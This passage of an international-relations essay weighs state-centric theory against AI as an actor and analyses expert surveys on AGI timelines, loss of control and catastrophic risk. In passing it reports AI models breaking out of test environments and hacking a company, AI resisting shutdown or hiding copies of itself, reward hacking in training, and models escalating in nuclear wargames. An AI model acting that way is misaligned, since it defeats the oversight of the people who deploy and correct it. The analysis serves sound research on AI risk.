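People have long misused technology to do harm. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, without AI. Baele and Bukhari note that a drug discovery company showed that its AI model could also find thousands of previously unknown toxic agents usable as chemical weapons. There is no known comparable mass attack by an AI system acting for its own purposes, so an official with a limited budget has good reason to start with dangers that have already killed people.

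States also still hold most of the world's organized force. They have the armies, the police and the legal power to cut off a data center's electricity, so a theory that left them out would be much worse than one that left out companies. Technology companies are powerful, but *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) predicts that they will cooperate with governments on some matters and fight them over others, rather than replace states.

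Policy also has to be directed at people or institutions. A government can deter a rival, fine a company or arrest a smuggler, but it can't put a model on trial. Treating AI as an actor may even make people less accountable, if an officer can say that the machine chose the target or a company can say that its model decided to cheat. Treating AI as a tool keeps attention on who built the system, who switched it on and who was supposed to be supervising it.

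Existing theories do explain some things. Burton, in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, asks whether anyone would discard the security dilemma when studying AI, and considers realism a useful starting point. Governments that race to build a dangerous system because they fear each other behave much as realism predicts, whatever the system later does.

The argument about addressees is the most convincing of these, but a government can be responsible for controlling an AI system without being the source of the danger. Health ministries, for example, are the right addressees for cholera policy, but nobody explains an outbreak by the ministries' interests. The argument from precedent is weaker in this field than it would be in most others, because the strategists of the golden age became known for studying a nuclear war that has never happened.

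### Engines that plan and companies that know more

Kreps is right that AGI need not be a person, but IR scholars have never required actors to be people. "China wants Taiwan" is shorthand for what millions of officials, soldiers and party members do together, and scholars say it because it helps them predict what will happen. They can apply the same test to a machine. Anyone who plays against a chess program does better by assuming that it is trying to win, even though it has no feelings.

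Kreps's definition of AGI includes the ability to plan autonomously. A system with that ability passes this test whenever its behavior is easier to predict from a goal than from its owner's instructions. Whether a particular system does so is an empirical question, but scholars who treat AI as a tool assume in advance that none does.

State-centrism also has trouble accounting for the companies that build AI. Bode points out that governments and international organizations put company representatives on expert panels and invite them to events such as Britain's AI Safety Summit because they assume these people have the knowledge officials need. The companies also shape the rules less directly. Without binding international law, the people who design and use AI set standards in practice through decisions about data and design, which diplomats don't see.

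In a model with two rival states, each government chooses how much risk to take, but Anthropic, a company, decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview first. A government can overrule such a decision only if it learns of the danger in time, and it may have to rely on the company to explain that danger. This casts much more doubt on the claim that states control events than on the claim that they hold coercive power.

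Bode also describes scholars who think the arms-race framing is itself harmful, because it makes the great powers look like the only participants who matter and hides opportunities for cooperation. Most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America then appear as bystanders, although an AI system that nobody controls would threaten them too.

### Humanity as the thing to protect

Some IR scholars already work outside these assumptions. Nathan Sears's *Existential Security* (2020) proposes a framework for threats that could end civilization or kill everyone. The framework replaces the state with humankind as the thing that security policy should protect, and extends the time frame across generations. It covers only threats that people create, which include AI.

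Sears built on the work of Daniel Deudney, an American political theorist, whose *historical security materialism* holds that the available technology of destruction limits which political arrangements can keep people safe. Walls once made small cities defensible, but cannon helped make the walls obsolete, and the cities needed the protection of larger states. On this view, nuclear weapons did something similar to large states, which can no longer protect their people through strength alone. Sears argued in *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* that the growing number of existential threats overturns established ideas about security and survival. For instance, a state that arms itself more heavily may make its own destruction more likely.

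This work shows that extinction can be a serious subject for IR theory. According to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), Sears studied why great powers do or don't cooperate against dangers that include "unaligned" AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens. He changed whom security policy is meant to protect, but nation states and global institutions remain the main actors in his framework. Later work in this tradition, such as *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025), has concentrated on nuclear weapons and the case for abolishing them.

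Critical security scholars, who study how people come to treat something as a threat, doubt this approach. *Existential security* (2023), a response that shares its main title with Sears's article, traces the study of existential risk to a tradition that treats dangers as objective facts and pays little attention to the politics of describing them. The criticism applies well to AI because the companies that warn most loudly about superintelligence are often building it, and their role as experts on the danger may give them influence over the rules. This is a good reason to check their claims, though it doesn't make them false.

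### Agency without people

Other scholars object to the idea that only humans and their organizations act. *What We Talked About At ISA*, a 2011 post on the IR blog The Disorder of Things, criticized the discipline for writing as if its actors had no bodies or machines, even though almost every issue in IR involved technology. It recommended science and technology studies, which examines how people and technologies shape each other. Hoijtink and Leese's *Technology and Agency in International Relations* (2019) brought that approach into IR more systematically. The more radical versions, often called *posthuman*, treat agency as something that emerges from people and things together.

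Suppose a targeting system ranks a thousand people by how likely they are to be enemy fighters, and an officer with 20 seconds for each name approves the first hundred. The officer made every decision, but would have approved different people if the designers had used other data, so it is hard to say that either the officer or the software alone chose the targets. Scholars who study such shared decisions are well prepared to notice when human control has become a formality, which state-centric theories usually overlook.

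Scholars who attribute agency to anything that makes a difference to events are less prepared to say which systems are dangerous. Their definition covers the railway timetables of 1914 as much as an AI agent that can write and revise its own plans. But an AI agent might hide a copy of itself when people try to change it, a risk that armies did not face when they changed their timetables.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London comes closer to that problem with more traditional tools. His contribution to the 2024 forum starts from the old idea in strategic studies that the minds of decision-makers shape conflict, and argues that AI could be especially disruptive because it changes who the decision-makers are. Humans evolved a talent for guessing what others think and intend. Payne believes AI lacks this social background, although he thinks language models may soon have some version of the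 ability.

He had earlier argued that AI would be good at tactics and poor at strategy. He now thinks that distinction matters less than whether a decision depends on social meaning, as even small tactical decisions can. For example, a drone escorting a piloted fighter may have to decide how much to endanger the pilot to win a dogfight. That decision depends on how much the pilot's life is worth, which flying skill can't determine.

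Payne also notes that today's AI, unlike human commanders, has no innate biological drive to survive. That removes one reason for a system to resist being switched off. But AI safety researchers have worried for years that a system might still resist because it can't finish its task once someone shuts it down.

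## What surveys of security experts show

Published articles are an imperfect guide to what people in the field expect, so it helps to ask them. A scholar can use a theory that treats AI as a tool and still believe that AI systems will one day act on their own. Experts' expectations also matter because governments act on what they believe about the world, as they did in 1914 and 1940. Between November 2025 and July 2026, three American think tanks surveyed security experts about AI.

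### Who answered

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran the most detailed survey, with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that IST invited 350 people and that 111 completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. IST offered each respondent $150 and asked more than 70 questions. Respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals, and 87% had served in the US government, typically for about ten years.

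IST found these people through its professional contacts and others those contacts suggested, a convenience sample that doesn't represent security officials in general. Ninety-three percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 55% named technology or technology policy as a main field. The sample probably includes few officials who rarely think about AI. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to spend 40 minutes on the questions.

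Only 42 of the 111 respondents answered the section on cybersecurity, 42 answered the one on nuclear weapons, and 25 answered the one on chemical and biological weapons. Even in a random sample, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points for all 111 respondents, 15 points for a group of 42, and 20 points for a group of 25.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) started its survey on the same day as IST and closed it on June 16. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* describes 362 responses from CFR members and a network of foreign policy institutes abroad, although only 237 people answered every section. Of the 232 who gave their background, about 65 (28%) named IR or security studies as their main field. A third worked in private companies outside the AI industry, and 84% lived in North America. The results are broken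 down by age but not by profession, so they don't show whether the security specialists disagreed with the others.

The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* has the largest and most international group of respondents, 447 strategists and forecasters who are citizens of 72 countries. They came from the think tank's network and answered in November and December 2025. About half were American, and roughly three-quarters were men. AI was one of many topics in the survey, along with NATO, Taiwan and climate change.

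### AGI within a decade

Most respondents in the two surveys that asked about AGI expected it within about ten years. The Atlantic Council defined AGI as a system that could match or exceed human cognitive abilities in any task, and 58% of its respondents thought the world would have one by 2036. The median best guess among IST's respondents was 2032, and 80% expected AGI by 2035. Their median date for superintelligence was 2038, though twenty of them thought AI would never reach it.

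These answers are far from Kreps's view that AGI is decades away. The literature often sets AGI aside, but an article about AI and strategy in the 2030s that does so omits something most of these experts expect to exist.

The dates are less precise than they look. IST asked each person to name the years by which AGI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Seventeen people gave years that contradicted each other. For example, AGI can't have a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 but only a 10% chance by 2035. IST kept only the middle date from these seventeen. Two more people apparently entered their years in reverse order. Some of the seventeen may have misread the question, but about 15% is a high share for a mistake of this kind, and the same people went on to estimate the chance of losing control of AI.

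The Atlantic Council's respondents were fairly optimistic about AI. Fifty-six percent expected it to have a positive effect on global affairs over the next decade and 32% did not, a slightly narrower gap than the year before. They were more pessimistic about the world overall, with 63% expecting it to be worse off in 2036 and more than 40% expecting another world war. Thirty percent chose war between major powers as the biggest threat to global prosperity, while 14% chose job losses and economic disruption from technology such as AI, up from 6% a year earlier.

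### Losing control

IST asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents put the probability at 10% or higher.

Half of the survey's respondents put the chance that AI would escape human control at 33% or less. About a quarter put it at 75% or more, so the share who thought loss of control more likely than not must lie between a quarter and a half. Two accounts have misreported this result. The web summary of the survey, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, gives 33% as the share of respondents who expected AI to escape human control. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that, at the launch event, one of the survey's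 authors described respondents as "very confident" that it would happen.

An experiment on a different subject shows how much this distinction can matter. The Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) Project at William & Mary polls IR scholars across the United States. For *TRIP Snap Poll 22 Report*, Peterson, Powers and Tierney (2025) asked about half of their respondents whether China would use military force against Taiwan in the next year. Only 5% answered yes, 59% answered no and 36% didn't know. The other half rated the likelihood on a slider from 0 to 100, and their average was 30. A group can therefore give an event an average probability of 30% even if hardly any of its members would predict it.

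People who have no idea how likely an event is may also choose a number near the middle of the scale, which raises the average for unlikely events. This could explain some of IST's answers about loss of control.

Respondents may not all have had the same event in mind. The web summary describes it as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", which is close to what AI safety researchers mean. But several respondents described a slower process in which people hand over one task after another until nobody can do or check the work. One worried about "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI." Someone who pictures a ministry that can't function without its software may reasonably give a much higher probability than someone who pictures a system copying itself to avoid shutdown.

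Respondents also disagreed about whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI. Thirty-nine percent were confident they would, another 5% were very confident, and 39% were skeptical. Of the 42 respondents in the cybersecurity section, none was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its task in cyberspace. Twenty-eight percent were somewhat confident, and 48% thought it depended entirely on the system's design and deployment.

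The survey's timing probably affected these answers. IST began collecting responses a few weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was powerful new evidence of what AI could do for hackers. It stopped just before OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. That incident came closer than any other to the loss of control respondents were estimating, so a survey a month later might have found higher figures.

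CFR's respondents also worried about loss of control, but as a possible cause of war. They thought that integrating AI into armed forces made conflict between great powers more likely, through loss of control of autonomous systems, faster cyberattacks and rushed decisions. Brandt and Segal give no percentage for this. Existing theories of escalation already cover the danger they describe, in which a weapon malfunctions and a government reacts out of fear, whereas an AI system that nobody can stop would be dangerous however governments reacted.

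### How much risk is too much

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) asked respondents how likely a catastrophe was before 2050, defining it as an event in which AI causes more than 10 million deaths. Twenty-six percent put the chance at 10% or higher. According to IST's summary, 40% put it at 5% or higher. A majority put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years at less than 1%.

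Respondents then chose the highest risk of catastrophe that society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The most common answer, chosen by 35%, was a risk of less than 1%. But 26% would accept a risk of 5% or more, including 12% who would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit. A 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people is an expected loss of two million lives.

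The survey's best-known result is that 61% of the people who gave a definite answer to both questions estimated the risk at or above the level they thought acceptable. IST's leaders wrote in the foreword that a majority of respondents had done so.

That claim is stronger than the data support. Only 56 people, about half the sample, gave definite answers to both questions. Of these, 25 (45%) put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 (16%) put it in the same range, and 22 (39%) put it lower. The 61% combines the first two groups, which total 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey. Only the first 25, a minority of the 56, were clearly over their own limits. The nine in the same range might be slightly over or slightly under, because respondents chose from bands such as "1% to under 5%" instead of giving exact numbers.

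The result is striking even in its weaker form. Twenty-five experienced officials and advisers think their country is taking part in something more dangerous than anyone should accept. It would be useful to know what they tell their superiors.

### What they would forbid

IST's respondents agreed much more about rules than about probabilities. They chose from a list of possible red lines for AI:

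| Red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI may not control nuclear command systems autonomously | 89% |
| AI may not start military action that could escalate between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of military operations | 65% |
| No lethal force without human authorization | 56% |
| No use of AI for mass surveillance | 52% |

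All seven rules limit what people may do with AI or hand over to it. None would stop a company from training a system that its engineers couldn't control, and such a system could break the rules even if the government followed them. They are good rules against reckless delegation, the danger that officers and diplomats know best. Respondents' top concern about military AI was also about delegation, or something close to it, with 62% listing decision cycles too fast for human commanders among their three main worries.

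IST also asked which kind of system AI developers should prioritize. Only 10% of respondents chose systems that are both highly autonomous and general-purpose, the kind the leading AI companies are building, while 78% preferred systems that are less autonomous, built for narrower purposes, or both. Yet respondents' discomfort hasn't turned into broad support for slowing down. When they weighed speed against safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned toward safety and 29% leaned toward speed.

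The experts were more united on diplomacy. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% were opposed. Fifty-four percent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation with China, while 7% expected it to reduce that risk. But of the ways to prevent a catastrophe that IST asked about, they thought testing models would be the most effective and international coordination the least. Vaynman and Volpe, who place AI in the "dead zone" for arms control, would probably agree more with these doubts about coordination than with the support for arms control.

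In this part of the survey, more than a third of the 111 respondents gave the lack of international norms for military AI the highest score on a scale from one to five, but none gave that score to any other diplomatic risk. It's hard to believe that so many people answered that way, so the result looks like an error.

The specialists mostly shared the worries described in earlier sections. In the cybersecurity group, 57% expected AI to favor attackers, although 81% expected it to improve every kind of cyber defense they were asked about. Both can be true if attackers benefit sooner or more than defenders. In the nuclear group, half were concerned about adding AI to nuclear command systems and 21% were positive about it. In the biological and chemical group, 52% thought AI favored attackers and 12% thought it favored defenders, but the group had 25 people, so each answer counts for about four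 percentage points.

### Who will hold the power

CFR asked about power among states and companies. Respondents moved a slider between a 2035 in which two or three actors can build the most advanced AI and one in which dozens can. Forty-six percent chose the side with few actors and 54% the side with many. Only 10% chose a score near the middle, between 40 and 60.

Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suggest that the two camps disagree about technology. Few can afford to compete if progress keeps depending on larger models and more computing power, but many can if someone finds cheaper methods. Sytsma's simulations, in which leads often grow, conflict in roughly the same way with the evidence that followers have stayed only months behind.

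Older respondents were also less likely to expect concentration: 32% of the 95 who were 65 or older did, compared with about 57% of the 129 between 35 and 64. CFR's narrow majority for diffusion therefore comes from its oldest members, and a survey of people still in government might well have found a majority expecting concentration.

Respondents disagreed much less about governance. More than 80% expected rules for AI to be fragmented in 2035, and only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping up with the technology. The most common view was that a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to a binding agreement among many countries. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. In their takeaways, Brandt and Segal restate this as 70% calling an accident the most likely trigger for change, but respondents could think an accident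 would have that effect without expecting one to happen.

Three-quarters of respondents expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over states, and nearly 70% thought AI companies would gain the most. Foreign policy experts seem more aware of companies' control over AI than state-centric theories would suggest. However, these answers are about political power and don't show whether the experts think the companies can control their own systems.

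### What professors think

None of these surveys measures what university scholars of international relations think about AI. A few scholars took part, but too few to analyze separately, and they weren't selected to represent their profession. The obvious place to look for their views is the TRIP Project's snap polls. According to *Snap Poll Methodology*, the project runs these short polls two or three times a year to learn scholars' views on issues that are still in the news.

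Five TRIP polls between 2023 and 2026 contain no question about AI. In July 2023, when ChatGPT was already widely known, Entringer Garcia Blanes, Gillooly and colleagues (2023), in *TRIP Snap Poll 18 Report*, asked 701 scholars about Ukraine, immigration and whether gun violence would keep foreign trade shows away. A year later, Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *TRIP Snap Poll 19 Report*, asked how important nine foreign policy issues were in the coming election, including terrorism, trade and public health, but not AI. That poll also had a section on tariffs on Chinese electric cars.

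The October 2024 poll was about the presidential election (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2024, *TRIP Snap Poll 21 Report*). The May 2025 poll with the Taiwan experiment covered trade, foreign aid, climate and health. In March 2026, Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues asked about the war with Iran (2026, *TRIP Snap Poll 24 Report*).

The omission doesn't prove that scholars are uninterested in AI, since short polls follow the news, but it leaves academics' views on the subject largely unmeasured. TRIP could easily fill this gap. We would learn more about the field from a single TRIP question about loss of control than from many more articles on autonomous weapons. In March 2026 TRIP contacted 6,088 scholars and 949 responded. Of these, 240 named international security as their main field, more than twice IST's whole sample. TRIP also compares its respondents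 with the full population of American IR scholars by gender, rank and type of university, so readers can see how representative they are on those measures.

### How AI researchers answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known survey of people who build AI. In late 2023, the research team surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047.

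IST's median for AGI was 15 years earlier, but this doesn't mean that officials are more excited about AI than researchers are. IST asked more than two years later, after very fast progress, and its question about human-level knowledge and intelligence didn't require machines to be cheaper than people. Wording alone can change forecasts by decades. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines could do every task, the date for an even chance was 2047. When they asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, it was 2116, although an occupation is only a collection of tasks.

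The answers about risk are more interesting to compare, as long as the events are kept apart:

| Survey | Event | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 2026 | AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 2026 | AI causes more than 10 million deaths before 2050 | Most below 5% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 2026 | AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Most below 1% |
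| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same outcome, because people can't control AI | Median 10% |

The last two rows can't both be right, because a disaster from one cause can't be more likely than a disaster from any cause. Different researchers answered the two versions, and naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. This alone could account for a five-point difference between surveys.

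Security experts thought loss of control was likely but extinction very unlikely. The researchers gave the worst outcomes a higher probability, but their question also covered a future in which people survive without any power. The two groups may disagree more about what would happen after people lost control of AI than about whether they will lose it. Nobody has tested this by asking both groups the same questions.

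Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the 272 AI experts in an MIT-led 2026 survey agreed that information and national security were among the three sectors most vulnerable to AI risks over the next five years.

### Why misuse still comes first

IST's respondents also ranked the top three threats AI poses to US national security. Seventy-two percent included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Disinformation came second with 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI each got 39%.

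This result seems hard to reconcile with a one-in-three chance of losing control, and the two results come largely from the same people. If 72% put misuse in their top three and 87% gave loss of control at least a 10% chance, then at least 59% must have done both.

A ranking of risks, however, depends on how much damage each would do as well as how likely it is. An expert who sees a 90% chance of serious AI-enabled attacks in the next ten years and a 33% chance of losing control, and who expects each to do the same damage, should rank misuse first. Loss of control should rank higher only if the expert expects it to do more than about 2.7 times as much damage.

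IST's respondents apparently expect most cases in which people lose control of AI to fall short of catastrophe. If a typical respondent gives loss of control a 33% chance and an AI catastrophe with 10 million deaths at most a 5% chance, then at most about 15% of loss-of-control cases could end in such a catastrophe, even if nothing else caused one. The rest would have to be milder, such as a system that causes expensive trouble until people isolate it. Many AI safety researchers would put the catastrophic share far higher, because they think losing control could be permanent and could kill everyone.

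The choice of options also favored misuse. "Adversarial misuse" covered both biological and cyber weapons, two of the field's greatest fears, so anyone who worried about either could choose it. Among the leading options, the gradual ceding of agency was the closest to loss of control, but an expert who feared a sudden escape by a deceptive system might not have recognized that fear in it. IST also showed everyone the options in the same order, which can help those near the top.

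Respondents were ranking threats to the United States, and most had spent years working for its government, which employs people to watch adversaries. When a thief steals a model or a terrorist makes a pathogen, the government has someone to deter, arrest or sanction. An official who thinks an American company may lose control of its own system has no obvious office to warn, and some respondents complained that no framework existed for acting on such a warning. Misuse may therefore rank first because it is more likely, because it seems more urgent, or because officials are already responsible for dealing with it.

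Some respondents argued that AI is better understood as a strategic environment than as a tool. In their view, this environment changes deterrence and leaves less time for decisions. This approach is broader than counting weapons, but it still treats states as the actors.

The survey suggests that security experts who already work on AI rank loss of control below misuse for some reason other than thinking it far-fetched. They may expect it to be survivable, or they may not see it as their responsibility. IST could find out by asking the same people how likely each danger is, how many people it would kill, and who should deal with it.

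## How well security scholars understand AI systems

An expert who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 33% may have spent years studying how models behave or may have read a few newspaper articles, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. The estimate's value depends on what the expert knows, and people who understand one aspect of AI often don't understand others.

One kind of knowledge is how developers train models and why the models fail. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage describes the usual training method. A language model first learns language and facts from huge amounts of internet text. Developers then give it harder and harder problems and reward the attempts that succeed, a form of trial and error called *reinforcement learning*. Because developers reward any attempt that passes their check, a model can learn to pass the check without solving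 the problem. A second kind of knowledge is what current models can do, which goes out of date within months, and a third is how fast they are improving. A programmer who uses AI all day may know its abilities very well without knowing how training works.

Arguments about AI and security depend on this knowledge to different degrees:

| Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Will a second model report the software flaws that the first one hides? | How training shapes models |
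| Can AI agents make up for a ministry's shortage of engineers? | What current models can do |
| Will a rival's lead in AI last long enough to be worth attacking over? | How fast models improve |
| Can a submarine stay hidden if its commander picks routes by flipping a coin? | Hardly anything about AI |

Fearon can therefore be right about the coin flips without taking a view on what aims AI systems might have. Loss of control is harder to analyze because it requires all three kinds of knowledge. Analysts have to judge whether training produces unwanted aims, whether the system can act on them, and, if it cannot yet, how soon it could.

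### What experts say about their own knowledge

In a Council on Foreign Relations survey reported by Brandt and Segal, 39% of respondents rated their familiarity with technical developments in AI as four or five on a five-point scale, compared with 73% for international relations or global governance. Only 11% claimed deep expertise in AI, while 36% claimed it in international relations.

Even 39% probably overstates the share of foreign policy experts who rated their understanding highly, because 17% of the respondents who described their work were AI or computer science researchers. If all of these researchers gave themselves a high rating, only about 27% of the other respondents did. The ratings also reflect confidence as much as knowledge. More than half of the respondents use language models at work every day, so more of them use the products regularly than claim to understand the technology.

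Of the respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 85% work on AI risks or opportunities. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked them to name the biggest gap in the US national security community's understanding of AI. The most common complaint was about speed, and one respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Respondents described officials who assume they have more time than they do, and colleagues who are only now starting conversations that specialists had years ago.

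Many others complained that agencies lack the technical staff to check what vendors tell them. An official who can't test a model has to take the company's word for what it does, and the company can use that dependence to shape policy. Several respondents wanted the government to fund research into where AI fails in security work. They also preferred sharing information with industry to a new Manhattan Project, which they thought would tie the government even more closely to a few firms.

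A separate group worried that officials trust today's models too much. They called language models unreliable and wanted human experts to check the output in detail, and one thought AI should have no part in national security decisions. Other respondents said the community makes both mistakes, for instance by overrating what models can do now and underrating how hard it is to fit them into military equipment. These complaints are compatible, because the same official can expect too much of current models and too little of future ones.

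The answers are weaker evidence than the survey's percentages because the question assumed that a gap existed, answering was optional, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give no counts for most of these views. Respondents were also describing their colleagues' ignorance rather than their own. But events soon illustrated the complaint about vendors. In July and August 2026, several AI models broke out of their test environments and acted against real systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask what the test instructions had said, since outsiders can't otherwise tell whether the behavior came from the model's own tendencies or from a badly written test. A government without people who understand training and testing has to accept the developer's answer.

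### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether knowing more about AI leads people to rely on it more sensibly, using about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They focused on *automation bias*, which means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. In 2003, for example, mistakes by the Patriot missile's automated identification system and by crews who routinely went along with it contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

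Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds an adviser then offered an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could switch to it. The researchers varied whether they described the adviser as an AI system or a human analyst, and whether they said it had been thoroughly tested or was still in testing.

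Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, using a short quiz and questions about what the person had read, heard and used. When the advice came from AI, the chance of participants switching their answer was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. They connect this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

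Switching isn't always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. The low figure at the top of the scale is also based on few people. The average score was 0.23 out of 1, and only 25 participants got both quiz questions right. A more useful result is that, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of accurate decisions about AI advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

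Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier study. In the easier rounds where the AI system disagreed with a participant's first answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. When the researchers counted only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were about 8% and 18%.

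The cadets knew more about AI, but this doesn't seem to explain their advantage. Once the researchers took into account who was a cadet, a person's background in AI made no clear difference. But the researchers tested only for a steady rise or fall with knowledge, so they could have missed a curve like the one in the first study. Military training may explain the result, or West Point may admit unusually careful people. The two groups also took the test three years apart, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

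Cadets were no better than civilians at accepting correct AI advice. They rejected it in 44% of the rounds, and civilians did so in 45%. This mistake can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after overriding a computer system that had correctly identified it.

Nobody has run the experiment on security scholars. If the first study's curve applies to them, the most worrying group is those who have read a fair amount about AI and used it a little. A third of the Council's respondents rated themselves three out of five on AI. They sound like that group, though the two scales aren't comparable.

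### Two forecasts from September 2025

Kreps and Brundage, writing in the same collection, made very different assumptions about how fast AI would advance. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, or between 2040 and 2055, although she allowed that autonomous agents and other precursors might come sooner. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, but he took no position on robots.

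In December 2026, AI agents write most of the leading labs' code, finish day-long programming jobs, and solve famous mathematical problems. They already do a good deal of the autonomous reasoning and planning that Kreps's definition of AGI requires. Her definition also requires learning, at which they are weaker. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that models can forget old tasks when developers train them on new data. Kreps's dates for AGI could still be right if the remaining problems turn out to be very hard, but AI agents already meet much of her definition at least 14 years before the earliest date she gives.

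Her argument that fast progress is safer because it shortens the ambiguous period before AGI depends on how far away AGI is. Cutting that period from 25 years to ten would remove 15 years of danger. But if AGI is three years away anyway, going faster shortens the period very little, and companies lose time they could have spent on testing. A short timeline weakens her case for openness much less, since governments with less time have more need to know what their rivals are doing.

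Brundage's main forecast has a year left. It is about what computers can do, not what employers use them for, so people still working in offices in 2028 wouldn't refute it. He also expected that by the end of 2025 AI would transform cybersecurity and be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics. He was months too early. Claude Mythos Preview, which changed how the security industry worked, came a little over three months after that deadline, and the most famous mathematical proofs came later in 2026.

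Two authors are too few to compare two professions fairly. Security experts surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology gave a median guess of 2032 for AGI, which put them closer to Brundage than to Kreps.

The two also explain models' errors differently, which may matter more than the dates. Kreps attributes hallucinations to the statistical way models work and says they are becoming less frequent. Brundage is more worried that training rewards answers people accept, whether or not they are true. Progress will solve much of the problem if Kreps has found the main cause, but if Brundage has, false answers from more capable models could be harder to detect.

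### Can a machine command an army?

Hunter and Bowen (2023) argued in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that AI would be of limited use in military command, however much data or computing power it had. They distinguished *induction*, which generalizes from many examples, from *abduction*, which guesses the best explanation for a few facts. Suppose an enemy abandons a bridge it has held for weeks. A machine trained on a thousand withdrawals would infer by induction that the enemy is retreating. A good commander would notice that the enemy left the bridge standing and suspect a trap. Hunter and Bowen thought that war required abduction, that machine learning could only do induction, and that induction couldn't replace abduction.

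They submitted the article in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In an endnote, they wrote that general AI existed only in science fiction and that no known research program could lead to it. They took a risk by relying on one book for this, Erik Larson's *The Myth of AI*.

The argument about logic has also held up poorly. An AI agent looking for a bug sees a program fail, guesses at the cause and runs a test to check the guess, which is abduction by any ordinary description. Even if the underlying computation is still statistical, as a defender of the article could reply, that would mean enough induction can produce abduction, and the distinction between the two no longer shows what machines can't do.

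Hunter and Bowen consider *undecidability* the biggest obstacle to AI command in war. A problem is undecidable if no procedure can give the right answer in every case. They cite research on the card game Magic: The Gathering, whose rules are so flexible that players could in principle build a working computer out of the cards, so no method can always work out who will win. But undecidability only rules out a perfect general, which armies have never had, and some people play Magic very well despite it.

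These scholars' doubts about AI in war have held up better. No government is known to have let a model run a campaign, and war is harder for AI to learn than software because an enemy changes its plans when someone starts looking for it. But Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps with 20 people and the Maven Smart System, an AI tool for finding targets, performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to do in minutes what had taken hours or days. If targeting is part of command, AI's use in command is already more than limited, though commanders still made the decisions.

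### Scholars who test models

Some security scholars now run experiments on AI models instead of arguing about them in general terms. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) describes two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

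Payne wanted longer games in which players could build a reputation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 crises. Each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions were described only in words and ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one and informed only the player who had made the move.

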